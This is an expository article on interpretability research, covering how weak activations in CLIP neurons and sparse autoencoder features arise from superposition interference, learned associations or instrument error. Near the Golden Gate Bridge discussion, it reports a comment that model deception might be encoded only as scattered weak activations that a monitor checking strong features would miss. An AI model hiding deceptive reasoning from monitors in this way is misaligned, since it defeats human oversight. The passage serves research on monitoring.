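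Frequency also affects how long related words keep overlapping as models get larger. Both the months and the first ten Roman numerals formed ordered shapes in small models. As dimensions were added, the months became nearly perpendicular first, while the numerals, which are rarer, kept their order. Chance interference also falls with width and tends to be worse for rare concepts, so both patterns are weaker evidence that a faint response is noise. A response that disappears in a larger model may still have been a learned association, which the larger model can store without overlap.

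### Interference by mechanism, association by cause

Suppose the "Christmas" feature gives a small positive reading on a text that mentions December and snow but not Christmas. The feature's own value is zero, so the reading is entirely interference. But this interference is caused by a learned association. "December" has a positive overlap with "Christmas" because the two words occurred together in training, and training would not have favored that overlap if they had been unrelated.

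Telling noise from association therefore requires asking which term of the equation produced the reading and why that term has the value it does. Subtracting the predicted interference answers only the first question, because it removes any association stored in the overlaps along with the noise. Answering the second requires comparing the overlaps with the training data to see whether pairs that occur together overlap more than other pairs.

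A weak activation can reflect a clear association without being correct or useful. In the Wikipedia task, the right answer for an absent word is always zero, so any response to "December" on the "Christmas" feature is an error when Christmas isn't mentioned. The error survives training because the same overlap helps more often when both words are present. A language model instead predicts the next word, so a weak expectation of "Christmas" after "December" could be useful. Experiments on the autoencoder can't show whether language models use weak activations this way.

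An overlap can also be meaningful when the model barely represents the feature. Prieto and colleagues looked separately at words for which the model recovered less than 30% of the variance, and these still clustered by meaning. In the smallest Wikipedia model, the science words even formed subgroups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the model reconstructed many of them poorly. The researchers interpret this as the model's best estimate from the surrounding words. For example, the model might place "nebula" among astronomical terms without reliably distinguishing it from the others. A weak activation can therefore make sense to a person even when the model cannot distinguish the two concepts.

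Some meaningful arrangements do not come from concepts that occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction between pairs of the 1,000 largest cities in the United States. Each pair appeared only once, so the data contained no pattern of which cities go together. The network still learned something like a map, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy on the task was 98%. It fell to 93% when they kept only the coordinates in the city representations, and to 22% when they removed the coordinates and kept everything else.

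They call such features value-coding because each one holds a quantity that the network calculates with. Two nearby cities would have similar representations because their coordinates are similar, so a unit that responds to one might respond faintly to the other. That faint response would be neither superposition noise nor a record of co-occurrence. On a plot, it can look much like the circle of months, so a sensible pattern among weak activations doesn't establish where the pattern came from.

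### How far the result carries into language models

All of these models are small, and researchers chose their features in advance. Prieto and colleagues say that the bag-of-words setting does not capture the full richness of language model representations and that they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates. They also found clusters and a circle of months in a small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. But they trained it to report which words had appeared so far, which is more like the original task than like predicting the next word.

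Better evidence about language models comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Their theory covers word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a simple model learns for each word from co-occurrence alone. For two words *i* and *j*, the relevant quantity is approximately

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

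where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that they occur near each other and $P_i P_j$ is the probability expected by chance. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two word vectors reproduces this quantity. In that setting an overlap simply is a measure of association.

Karkada and colleagues prove that if the co-occurrence of months depends only on the interval between them, their vectors must form a circle with smaller ripples. Vectors trained on Wikipedia matched the prediction, and so did the internal representations of a large language model. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry, with the circle of months and, for musical chords, the circle of fifths as special cases. The language model's match with the prediction suggests that co-occurrence shapes the geometry of language models too, but this evidence is correlational,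 because nobody in these experiments changed a large model's training data to see whether its representations would change.

Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics and computed new word embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the deleted statistics. The months' co-occurrences with other words had preserved this information. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

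Two concepts can therefore acquire a positive overlap by occurring with the same other concepts, even if they never appear together. An investigator who finds no text that mentions both can't conclude that a weak response is noise. The deletion experiment also makes it harder to define a learned association, since the link between two months did not depend on their occurring together.

Language models also differ from word embeddings by adjusting their representations to context. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that the ambiguous word "May" meant the month, the months' representations became more circular from layer to layer. An overlap that reflects average co-occurrence in an early layer may therefore change before the model produces its output. Karkada and colleagues' theory does not cover how context changes representations.

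The bag-of-words autoencoder also differs from the tools researchers use on language models. It uses the same weights to compress features and to read them out, whereas most sparse autoencoders have separate encoder and decoder weights. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) examines the effect of this difference, using sparse autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 16,384 features in the dictionary and about 40 active at a time.

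The interference between two features is measured by multiplying three quantities: the overlap of their decoder directions, how often both are active at once, and the average product of their activations when they are. If the features are never active together, their interference is zero, however much their directions overlap. A positive result means the interference is constructive, so the two features' contributions reinforce each other in the reconstructed activations.

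When Costa and Tolooshams forced the encoder and decoder to share weights of fixed length and allowed no bias, features that were often active together became nearly perpendicular, much like the correlated sets of Elhage and colleagues. With separate encoder weights, many of these pairs had positive overlaps instead. In that case, constructive and destructive interference together amounted to 40–50% of the total squared size of the reconstructed activations, and they partly cancelled to leave a positive balance of about 15–25%.

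This resembles the constructive interference in the Wikipedia models, but Costa and Tolooshams caution that they know only the features the sparse autoencoder found, not the language model's true features. A positive sign does not show that the interference improves the reconstruction, has a sensible meaning or affects the language model's behaviour.

They found that pairs of features that were often strongly active together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, but one feature's encoder weights barely responded to the other's decoder direction. Related features could therefore share part of their direction without making each other fire. If two such features both activate weakly on the same text, the overlap between their decoder directions is a poor explanation, and an investigator has to look at what the encoder is responding to.

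## Labelling what makes a neuron fire at each strength

Nobody has a complete list of the features in the photographs that activate a neuron in a large vision model, so researchers can't calculate the interference as Prieto and colleagues did for Wikipedia text. Instead, they look for what those photographs have in common, usually starting with the strongest activations. Network Dissection, an influential early method, names a neuron after the concept that best matches the top 0.5% of its activations. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) still begins by selecting images with consistently high activation.

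Goh and colleagues instead examined several of CLIP's neurons across their whole range, from the most inhibiting images to the most activating. Their paper credits one author, Nick Cammarata, with labelling more than 1,500 images for the three main case studies: a Trump neuron, a "mental illness" neuron and a neuron for part of Africa.

### From images to probabilities

The method follows *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a study of neurons that respond to curved edges. Goh and colleagues took held-out images from the same source as CLIP's training data and found the lowest and highest values that a neuron reached on them. They divided the interval between these values into bands of equal width and collected the same number of images for each band. A labeller then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The share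 of a band's images that belong to a category is an estimate of

$$P(\text{category} \mid \text{activation in this band}).$$

Each band needs an equal number of images because most images produce values near zero, and higher values become exponentially rarer. A random sample would consist almost entirely of images with values near zero. To fill the most extreme bands, the researchers had to check millions of images.

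The values come from before the ReLU, so they can be negative. *Curve Detectors* recommends using pre-ReLU values because the ReLU hides whether an inactive neuron was close to firing or strongly inhibited. Goh and colleagues express each value as a number of standard deviations from zero. A value of 30 would be practically impossible under a normal distribution, but these neurons' activations have much thicker tails and do reach it.

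The resulting plots show precision, the proportion of images in a band that belong to a category, but not recall, the proportion of the category's images that activate the neuron. Suppose a million images include 100 of Mike Pence. Forty of them fall in a medium band with 360 other images, and the remaining 60 fall near zero with 900,000 others. A sample of 50 images from each band would contain about five pictures of Pence in the medium band and almost certainly none near zero. The plot would suggest that the neuron responds reliably to Pence, although most of his pictures barely activated it.

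To measure recall, the researcher works in the opposite direction, collecting images of one category and recording how strongly each activates the neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) takes this approach and reports that a neuron's activations for one concept roughly follow a bell curve, with different means for different concepts. It assigns each concept a range around its mean. But an activation within a concept's range can be poor evidence for the concept. If 1% of inputs contain the concept, and the range covers 68% of those inputs and 10% of all others, only about 6% of the inputs in the range contain the concept.

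### The Trump neuron

Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images for the Trump neuron. More than 90% of the images that produced activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

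They also compared individuals directly. For each of eleven people, including Barack Obama, Steve Jobs and Nelson Mandela, they searched the web for pictures of the person giving a speech at a microphone, removed those that didn't clearly show the person's face, and took the median activation of the rest. A stage or a microphone can't explain differences between these people, because all of them were pictured with both. Trump's presence in the picture is also a less likely explanation for the response to Pence, because Trump is less likely to appear in a photograph of Pence giving a speech than in an ordinary news photograph of Pence.

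The neuron's response seemed to match an informal sense of how closely each person is associated with Trump. Goh and colleagues therefore describe such a neuron as "a landscape of person-associations, with the person themself as simply the tallest peak". They compare CLIP's neurons to topic features in word embeddings. Training on captions encouraged CLIP's image side to pick up relations between names that occur in text.

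This is good evidence against the unstructured interference assumed by the chance baseline, which would not be expected to make the neuron fire more strongly for Trump's colleagues than for other people. The evidence would be stronger with an independent measure of association, such as how often each name appears in captions with Trump's. The comparison instead relies on the researchers' sense of who is close to whom, and they already knew the activations when they judged the match.

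Images related to black and gay rights consistently produced strong negative values, but the labelled set contained only four of them, so the researchers searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each without first checking the activations. These reliably produced values between about −3 and −6 standard deviations. Specific symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr., produced values of −4 or below. An image of black teenagers raising their fists, a broader symbol, produced −2.5.

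Chance overlaps also produce negative values, but not on inputs that share a subject. The toy models suggest one possible explanation for the shared subject, since features that never occurred together in training ended up with opposite directions. The negative values could therefore be interference and still reflect the training data. The ReLU sets these values to zero, so later layers never receive them.

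### When medium activations have a different subject

The strongest activations of the "mental illness" neuron come from images of words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "therapy", and of insults such as "psycho". Low to middle activations come more from images of ordinary negative emotions, such as a sad or stressed face. The neuron also responds weakly to images of drugs. Images of sport, exercise and music events produce the most negative activations, and many photographs of pets and holidays also produce negative ones.

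The weaker responses are clearly related to the label, possibly because sad faces are partial evidence of mental illness or appear with the same captions. The label may also be too narrow, since a name such as "psychological distress" would cover most of the range. Goh and colleagues point out that people use "depressed" for ordinary sadness, so the captions may not separate sadness from mental illness.

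The third case study gives the clearest reason not to name a neuron from its strongest activations alone. The researchers labelled more than 400 images for a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Flags, country names, maps, television networks and other national symbols produced the highest values. Medium activations were far more common, and the images that produced them were mostly about ethnicity. The neuron responded to people of African descent, while people of other descent produced negative values. Someone who looked only at the top images would call this a country neuron, but it seems to respond to people's appearance in most of the images that activate it.

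Goh and colleagues suggest that the neuron adds up evidence about place. A person's ethnicity is visible in nearly any photograph of them but is weak evidence of where the photograph was taken, whereas a flag is rare but strong evidence. Under this graded-confidence explanation, the medium activations are a learned association. However, the researchers also describe a distinct change of regime between medium and strong activations, which they had not seen in any neuron they had previously studied closely. Two separate features that share the neuron, one for ethnicity and the other for national symbols, could produce the same pattern, so the labels fit both explanations.

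The images with the strongest negative values for this neuron included military vehicles and handguns. Goh and colleagues note that Ghana does relatively well on the Global Peace Index, and suggest that the neuron may have learned an "anti-association". If weapons had activated the neuron instead, news coverage of armed conflicts in Africa would have explained that equally well. Finding an explanation after seeing the result is therefore weak evidence for a learned association.

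### Maps, words and coincidences

Some CLIP neurons with no obvious connection to geography respond weakly to parts of a world map. An entrepreneurship neuron responds to California and a cold neuron to the Arctic. Goh and colleagues want to check these responses with other maps and with place names. An "angel" neuron responds both to California on a map and to the words "Los Angeles".

These checks are useful because a coastline on one map may happen to resemble something else that activates the neuron. A second map changes the colours and projection, and a place name replaces the shape with text. But the checks can't rule out a fixed overlap between the entrepreneurship neuron and a feature for California, which would produce the same faint response to every map of California and Californian city.

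CLIP's terrorism neuron also responds to images of the words "Islam" and "Muslim", and Goh and colleagues have evidence for this troubling link that doesn't depend on a single neuron. They recorded how the whole layer responded to pictures of individual words, then subtracted the average response to 10,000 English words to remove what all pictures of black text on white have in common. They compared words by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two words' lists of responses after scaling each list to length 1. "Terrorist" had a similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that doesn't contain "terror".

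Random directions in a layer of this size, about 2,560 neurons, would give a standard deviation of only 0.02. This baseline is too low because responses to real words are not random directions, but accidental crowding is still a poor explanation for 0.52. This is probably the study's best evidence that CLIP learned a harmful association.

Other links are more puzzling. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined" because the concepts overlap superficially, here mostly in spelling, and then each extends to unrelated things. The first neuron, for example, would also respond to things related to Philadelphia that don't look like the word.

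They suggest that conjoined neurons could be left over from early training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart. The words might also still be hard to distinguish in some cases, such as very large print, or conjoining them might help the network represent more concepts through superposition. Under either of the first two explanations, the link would come from visual confusion rather than from an association between the concepts or interference from superposition.

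The researchers have not ruled out coincidence, because each concept has many aspects that could match. Suppose a neuron responds to five unrelated themes and a person can think of ten words for each. That gives 1,000 pairs of words from different themes. If each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking alike by accident, the person has a 63% chance of finding at least one match. The same problem affects weak activations in general, since people can find a connection between most pairs of concepts if they consider enough aspects of each.

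### Ranges that match no concept

Goh and colleagues chose a few neurons and labelled them by hand. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) automated the labelling in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They mainly tested the last layer of a ResNet18 network trained to recognise places, using images in which people had outlined and named the objects. They used an algorithm to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest. For each range, they then searched for the best description made of up to three concepts joined by AND, OR or AND NOT.

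The search measures fit by intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Here *A* is the set of pixels where the neuron's activation falls in the range, and *C* is the set of pixels that match the description. The score is 1 when the two sets are identical.

For the lowest range, the descriptions were often lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few kept appearing for different neurons. La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks to find out why, and got descriptions like these for every range. They concluded that the search returns these default labels when activations are random, and they call a range with such a label unspecialised. The table gives their results for 128 neurons in each of two networks, one with a ReLU after the layer and one without. The last column is the average fit in the ReLU network.

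| Activation range | Unspecialised, with ReLU | Unspecialised, no ReLU | Average IoU, with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 37% | 60% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1% | 95% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0% | 30% | 0.10 |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% | 0.09 |

Without a ReLU, activations can be negative, so values near zero fall in the middle of the range. The unspecialised activations are therefore the ones near zero, and strongly negative ones usually have a subject, as in CLIP.

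The labels fit best in the lowest activation range, where they are least meaningful, because broad descriptions match broad ranges by chance. If a neuron's lowest range covers a random 30% of all pixels, a description that covers 5% of pixels has an expected score of about 0.04, while one that covers 60% has 0.25. A high score for a weak range is uninformative without a baseline, such as the score from the untrained network.

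The method can't establish that 93% of the lowest ranges are interference, because a description has room for only three concepts. If a neuron's weak activations reflect twenty different associations, each responsible for a small share of pixels, a list of colours can still get the best score. The description would probably miss the Trump neuron's response to Pence, since Pence is in very few of the images that activate the neuron weakly. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may either recognise nothing specific in this range or purposely ignore what is there. Masking the lowest range still changed some of the network's predictions, so the network may use a range even if it is unspecialised.

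The vocabulary also limits the search, which can only find concepts that someone has annotated. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced the human annotations with a model that outlines any concept a user names. In their main comparison, the fit for the lowest range was almost the same, at 0.21 compared with 0.22. But they gave the model the same list of concepts as the human annotators, so this shows that automatic outlines work about as well as human ones. It doesn't show whether a different vocabulary would explain the weakest activations.

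A better search is unlikely to improve the descriptions much. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the best description of a given length. Where concepts overlapped, the earlier search had missed the best description for 9% to 39% of neurons, depending on the network. For those neurons, the improvement was small, from an average score of 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet18. However, these figures are for the strongest activations.

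The better descriptions corrected some misleading labels. The old search described one neuron as responding to ball pits or flowers, except in dining rooms. No image in the data showed a ball pit in a dining room, so the exception was untested for ball pits. The best description applied it only to flowers.

Above the lowest ranges, La Rosa and colleagues found "progressive specialisation" in networks with a ReLU. As activations grew stronger, the concepts they matched went from general ones, such as buildings and sky, to specific objects. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Weaker activations also tended to surround the object that produced the strongest ones. Some of this may be an artefact, because a late layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels, and interpolating between them creates intermediate values around any peak.

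Other neurons responded to unrelated concepts at different activation strengths. One matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. By the researchers' count, which they call subjective, about 85% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, while about 15% responded to related concepts throughout. An earlier study by Mu and Andreas, which considered only the strongest activations, had found unrelated concepts in 31% of neurons.

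The increase from 31% to 85% doesn't show that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones. If each of the five ranges independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 84% of neurons would have at least one such range.

### Scoring a label on all inputs

According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a good explanation should describe which inputs cause high activation and which do not. Most human evaluations have tested only the first part, by showing people the images that activate a neuron most and asking whether the label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) say in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that such evaluations measure only recall. Goh and colleagues call the same quantity precision, because they test whether the neuron detects the concept, while Oikarinen and colleagues test whether the label recovers the neuron's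 activity.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept, using images from across the whole range of activations. They tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two vision models. The best method had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others had between 0.12 and 0.16. The researchers think the best method scored highest because it was the only one designed to fit the full range. Some of the others, based on language models, produced labels too specific to describe weaker responses.

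A correlation of 0.19 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variance in a neuron's activation. Interference can't account for all of the other 96%, because a concept that is either present or absent can't fully predict a graded response, and each label named only one concept. Labels with several concepts did better in an automated test, but in one of the models the score rose only from 0.30 to 0.35.

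Labelling errors also lower the correlation. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", the paid raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept is in 50 of 50,000 images, raters with this error rate would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. These errors especially distort the results for weak bands, where the labelled concept is usually rare. If 1% of a band's images show the concept, such raters would report nearly 14%. A careful expert would presumably make fewer mistakes, but small percentages in a weak band still need to be compared with those in the band around zero, where the same labeller's errors would also appear.

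### Why a theme does not settle origin or use

Goh and colleagues hid the activations from their labeller, so the labeller couldn't favour "related to Trump" for images known to activate the neuron. The categories were still a source of bias, because the team chose them partly based on what they already thought the neuron represented. A labeller with a category for Trump's associates will notice them, but may not notice that the remaining images share a type of lighting.

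Interference can produce even a theme that survives blind labelling. A person who labelled the inputs that raised the "Christmas" reading in the Wikipedia autoencoder would have found a clear seasonal theme, although much of that reading was interference. The Trump neuron's response to Pence could likewise be part of the neuron's own learned function, or it could come from an overlap between two features that often occur together. Both would reflect the training data, and the images would look the same in either case.

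A strong association also doesn't always produce even a weak activation. CLIP's Europe neuron responds to the names of European cities, but its general United States neuron usually doesn't respond to the names of American ones. More local neurons, such as one for the West Coast, respond instead. The network must have learned that these cities are American, so the United States neuron's lack of response is not evidence that the association is missing.

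Some concepts have no neuron to label. OpenAI researchers report that CLIP can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, although they found no San Francisco neuron. They believe the information is encoded in a direction or some more complicated shape. If it is a direction spread over many neurons, each might respond only faintly to the city. A labeller who examined those neurons one at a time could mistake CLIP's representation of San Francisco for noise.

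Labels describe how inputs affect a neuron and not how the neuron affects the output, but CLIP's structure gives some indication of use. Goh and colleagues approximate the score for an image and a caption as

$$\frac{x^{\top} W\, t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

where *x* lists the activations of the last layer of neurons on the image side, *t* represents the caption and *W* is a fixed matrix. For a given caption, each neuron therefore adds its activation multiplied by a weight. By this measure, the "mental illness" neuron contributes to captions about feeling "stressed", "anxious" or "mad".

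The formula has no threshold after these neurons, so a weak positive activation changes the score in proportion to its size, whether it comes from an association or from interference. The researchers call the approximation somewhat extreme because it ignores how CLIP combines different parts of an image. The Trump neuron's response to Pence would be only one of about 2,560 terms in the sum, and may be too small to change which caption scores highest.

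## Weak activations in sparse autoencoder features

A neuron in CLIP may respond faintly to a concept because several features share that neuron. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to remove this cause by giving each feature its own entry in a dictionary. Faint off-topic responses are less common in dictionary features but still occur, which suggests that shared neurons aren't the whole explanation. The autoencoder also introduces some errors of its own.

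### The Arabic-script feature

The best-measured case comes from a very small language model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on the 512 neurons of a model with a single layer. One of the features responds to Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use. The concept is easy to check automatically because Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Each token *s* received the score

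$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

which is positive if the token is more probable in Arabic-script text than in the data as a whole.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. It makes up 98% of the tokens with activations above 5 but only 25% of those on which the feature is barely active.

Three quarters of the faintest activations are therefore on tokens that don't look Arabic. But the remaining 25% is still about 190 times the base rate of Arabic tokens. If the faintest activations came only from interference by unrelated features, Arabic should be about as rare among them as it is everywhere else. So they must include some real responses to Arabic, mixed with something else.

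The same figures imply that the feature fires on at most about 3 in 10,000 non-Arabic tokens, even if it fires on every Arabic one. Normally distributed noise would cross a threshold 3.4 standard deviations above its mean about that often. Chance overlap could therefore explain the stray activations, but the figures don't show that it does.

Some of them may also be mistakes in the scoring. Bricken and colleagues studied a second feature that responds to DNA sequences, which they modelled as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G. At low activations, the feature often fired on text that was not scored as DNA. They read a sample of cases where the feature and the score disagreed, in both directions, and in all but two the feature had correctly indicated a DNA sequence. A space between two triplets of letters was enough to cause a scoring error.

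A Hebrew feature also fired weakly on other inputs, especially other languages with their own scripts. Interference could produce these weak activations, even though a person would probably see their obvious theme as a learned association between foreign scripts. In discussing a neuron that responds to several languages, Bricken and colleagues note that languages are natural candidates for superposition because they are essentially mutually exclusive.

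They were not very worried about weak activations, because larger activations have larger effects on the model's predictions. In a one-layer model, apart from a rescaling step, a feature adds its activation times a fixed set of weights to the scores of the possible next tokens, so an activation of 0.5 has a tenth of the effect of an activation of 5. When they weighted each activation by its size, most of the total came from Arabic text. For models with more layers, they say the argument rests on conjectures and heuristics and is not conclusive.

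### Scoring the features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Few concepts come with their own block of Unicode. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to compare each feature's description with the text that activated it. It used this scale:

| Score | How the description relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the activating words |
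| 2 | Loosely related to the activating words, or related to the text near them |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating words |

Scaling Monosemanticity scored roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For all four, the text matched the feature's proposed meaning less well as activations weakened. The bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

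Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to describe, and say the features are not representative. They also checked some of the scores by hand. A more important limitation is that the plots leave out text that doesn't activate a feature. Without scores for such text, we can't tell how often a random passage would get a 1 or a 2 for "popular tourist attractions", a description broad enough to fit much ordinary travel writing.

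The scale also measures how related a text seems to the feature's concept, which is only loosely connected to why the feature fired. A passage about Alcatraz might get a 1 or a 2 for the bridge feature whether the activation came from a learned association or from a chance overlap with a feature for islands. A 0 could mean noise or an association that Claude 3 Opus didn't recognise.

As with neurons, feature labels and the tests of them often rely on strong examples. The main test in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early study of the method, combines the strongest examples with random ones, which mostly have small activations, so a label can do well just by telling the two groups apart. The paper therefore also scores labels on random examples alone, to see how well a label based on the top examples explains the whole range of activations.

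### Is it a Golden Gate Bridge feature?

The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the feature's name because, in Anthropic's graph, the typical text on which the feature is active got a score of 0. The name fits only at very high activations, which the post estimates by eye to be less than 10% of the total. The post argues that although water can drown people, nobody would understand water very well if they thought of it as "the drowning liquid".

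The post also criticizes how Anthropic presented its examples. They were drawn from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength, so an interval with very few activations took up as much room on the page as one with many. The post suggests also giving the share of activations in each interval, which would take almost no effort and let readers see immediately how much of a feature's activity its label describes.

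A commenter agreed that researchers shouldn't interpret features by their strongest examples, but replied that strength matters. Instead of counting activations, the commenter suggested adding up their sizes and measuring the share that comes from text about the bridge. Suppose 10 out of 100 activations are about the bridge and have a value of 0.6 each, while the other 90 are irrelevant and have a value of 0.05 each. The bridge accounts for 10% of the activations but 57% of their total size. Which percentage matters depends on whether someone wants to know what the feature usually responds to or what it mostly contributes.

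Removing small activations harms the model's predictions. The same comment also raises the possibility that deception has no strong feature of its own and exists only as a combination of weak activations in several features with other names. Neither percentage would reveal this. Each activation would look like noise on its own, so a monitor that checked only for strong ones would miss the deception.

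The post's author suggested treating a feature as active only from about 50% of its maximum, so that a researcher sees the bridge feature only when the model is "strongly thinking about" the bridge. That would make the name accurate, but only by hiding the activations in dispute. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) similarly keeps only examples with an activation above 15 for labelling. Higher cut-offs left fewer features but made the remaining ones easier to interpret. A label produced this way describes the feature only at activations above 15, and the threshold should probably be included in the label.

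None of this shows that the bridge feature's irrelevant activations are noise. Suppose the bridge comes up in one in 100,000 passages overall, but in 5% of those that activate the feature weakly. Most weak activations would be irrelevant, yet a weak activation would make the bridge 5,000 times as likely to come up. The Arabic feature shows that this can happen. To check the bridge feature, a researcher would need to know how often the bridge comes up in ordinary text and at each activation level.

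### Related topics and borrowed words

Two examples from a text classifier show how varied the weaker activations of a single dictionary can be. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied a model that sorts news articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. Their dictionary has 6,144 features, exactly eight of which are active on each token.

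One feature responds most strongly to nuclear weapons. At activations between 1.58 and 2.02, on a scale that runs to about 3, it responds to international conflict more broadly, such as troops sent to Afghanistan and Iraq or a threat from Pakistan. One example in this range is only about a prime minister's return to politics. These activations are closer to moderate than weak, and the change looks gradual, as it would if the feature responded most to central examples and less to related ones. Separating nuclear weapons from other conflicts would also do little to help the classifier, since both usually belong in world news.

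The other feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle. Between 1.94 and 2.82, on a scale that runs to about 8, some of its activations are still about spacecraft, including SpaceShipOne and the Huygens probe, but others are not. In one article, the feature fires on "shuttled" in a sentence about people being moved around. Kerrigan and colleagues give "enterprise" as another example, because the article mentions the USS Enterprise, which they identify as an aircraft carrier, not the shuttle of that name.

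Neither case is good evidence of random overlap. "Shuttled" and "shuttle" are forms of the same word, and the classifier may not have fully separated the word's meanings. The other article describes something as "like something from the uss enterprise", which sounds more like the starship in *Star Trek*. Another text with an activation in the same range is about *Star Trek* fans, and NASA named the shuttle Enterprise after the starship. Whether an activation looks unrelated therefore depends on what the reader knows.

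Kerrigan and colleagues say that lower activations are commonly noisier, but they give only these two examples. The design of their autoencoder may also contribute to the noise, because it has to activate eight features on every token, even the meaningless padding tokens that fill out short articles. If five features are enough to describe a token, the autoencoder still activates three more.

### A feature that only the encoder sees

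The autoencoder can produce a weak activation even when the language model contains neither an association nor a faint trace of the concept. Suppose the dictionary has two directions of length 1, $d_A$ and $d_B$, with a dot product of 0.3. The input contains only B, at a value of 1, so the language model's activations are $x = d_B$. A linear readout along A's direction gives

$$d_A \cdot x = 0.3$$

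although A is absent. This is the same interference as in the toy models, but now it arises in the instrument.

A joint fit avoids the error by choosing the values of all the features together. It looks for the non-negative values *a* and *b* that minimise

$$\|x - a\,d_A - b\,d_B\|^2 + \lambda (a + b)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and λ sets the price of using features at all. The solution is *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 − λ/2 (for λ below 2). B already explains nearly everything, and what remains is a small error of length λ/2 in B's direction. Raising *a* would reduce the squared error at a rate of 0.3λ but add to the penalty at a rate of λ, so A stays at exactly zero.

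An ordinary autoencoder's encoder makes only one pass and does not do this calculation for each input. It can still get this example right, because its weights need not match the feature's direction. The weights $(d_A - 0.3\,d_B)/0.91$ give 1 when only A is present and 0 when only B is. But in a space of 768 dimensions, the weights for A can be exactly perpendicular to at most 767 independent directions. If the dictionary has 16,000 features, the weights for A will overlap with some of the others, and the encoder has to rely on the nonlinearity to remove the resulting interference.

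In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinear step can't fully match the best feature values that a separate calculation for each input could find. The shortfall is called the amortisation gap. Their theorem covers sparse inputs with up to *K* active features, where *K* is at least 2, compressed into a space with fewer dimensions than features but enough to make recovery possible in principle.

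The reason is geometric. With three features in two dimensions, the encoder computes three numbers from two, so the points it produces always lie on a plane. The correct feature values, where any two of the three features may be active, don't fit on one plane, and a nonlinearity applied to each number separately can't move every point to its correct place. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that even a sufficiently expressive encoder closes the gap only if it is trained well enough.

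The theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is or whether it takes the form of weak false activations. O'Neill and colleagues ran experiments on artificial data with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features at a time, measuring how well the recovered values correlated with the true ones. When all methods had the correct dictionary, replacing the encoder with a larger network improved the correlation by nearly 10%, and optimising the values for each input did better still. The gap grew with 1,000 features and 200 dimensions. However, the artificial features were independent of each other, and weak activations are hardest to explain when features are related.

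They also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model:

| Method | Average active features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoder | 35.7 | 0.061 |
| Larger encoder network | 31.1 | 0.055 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 18.6 | 0.070 |

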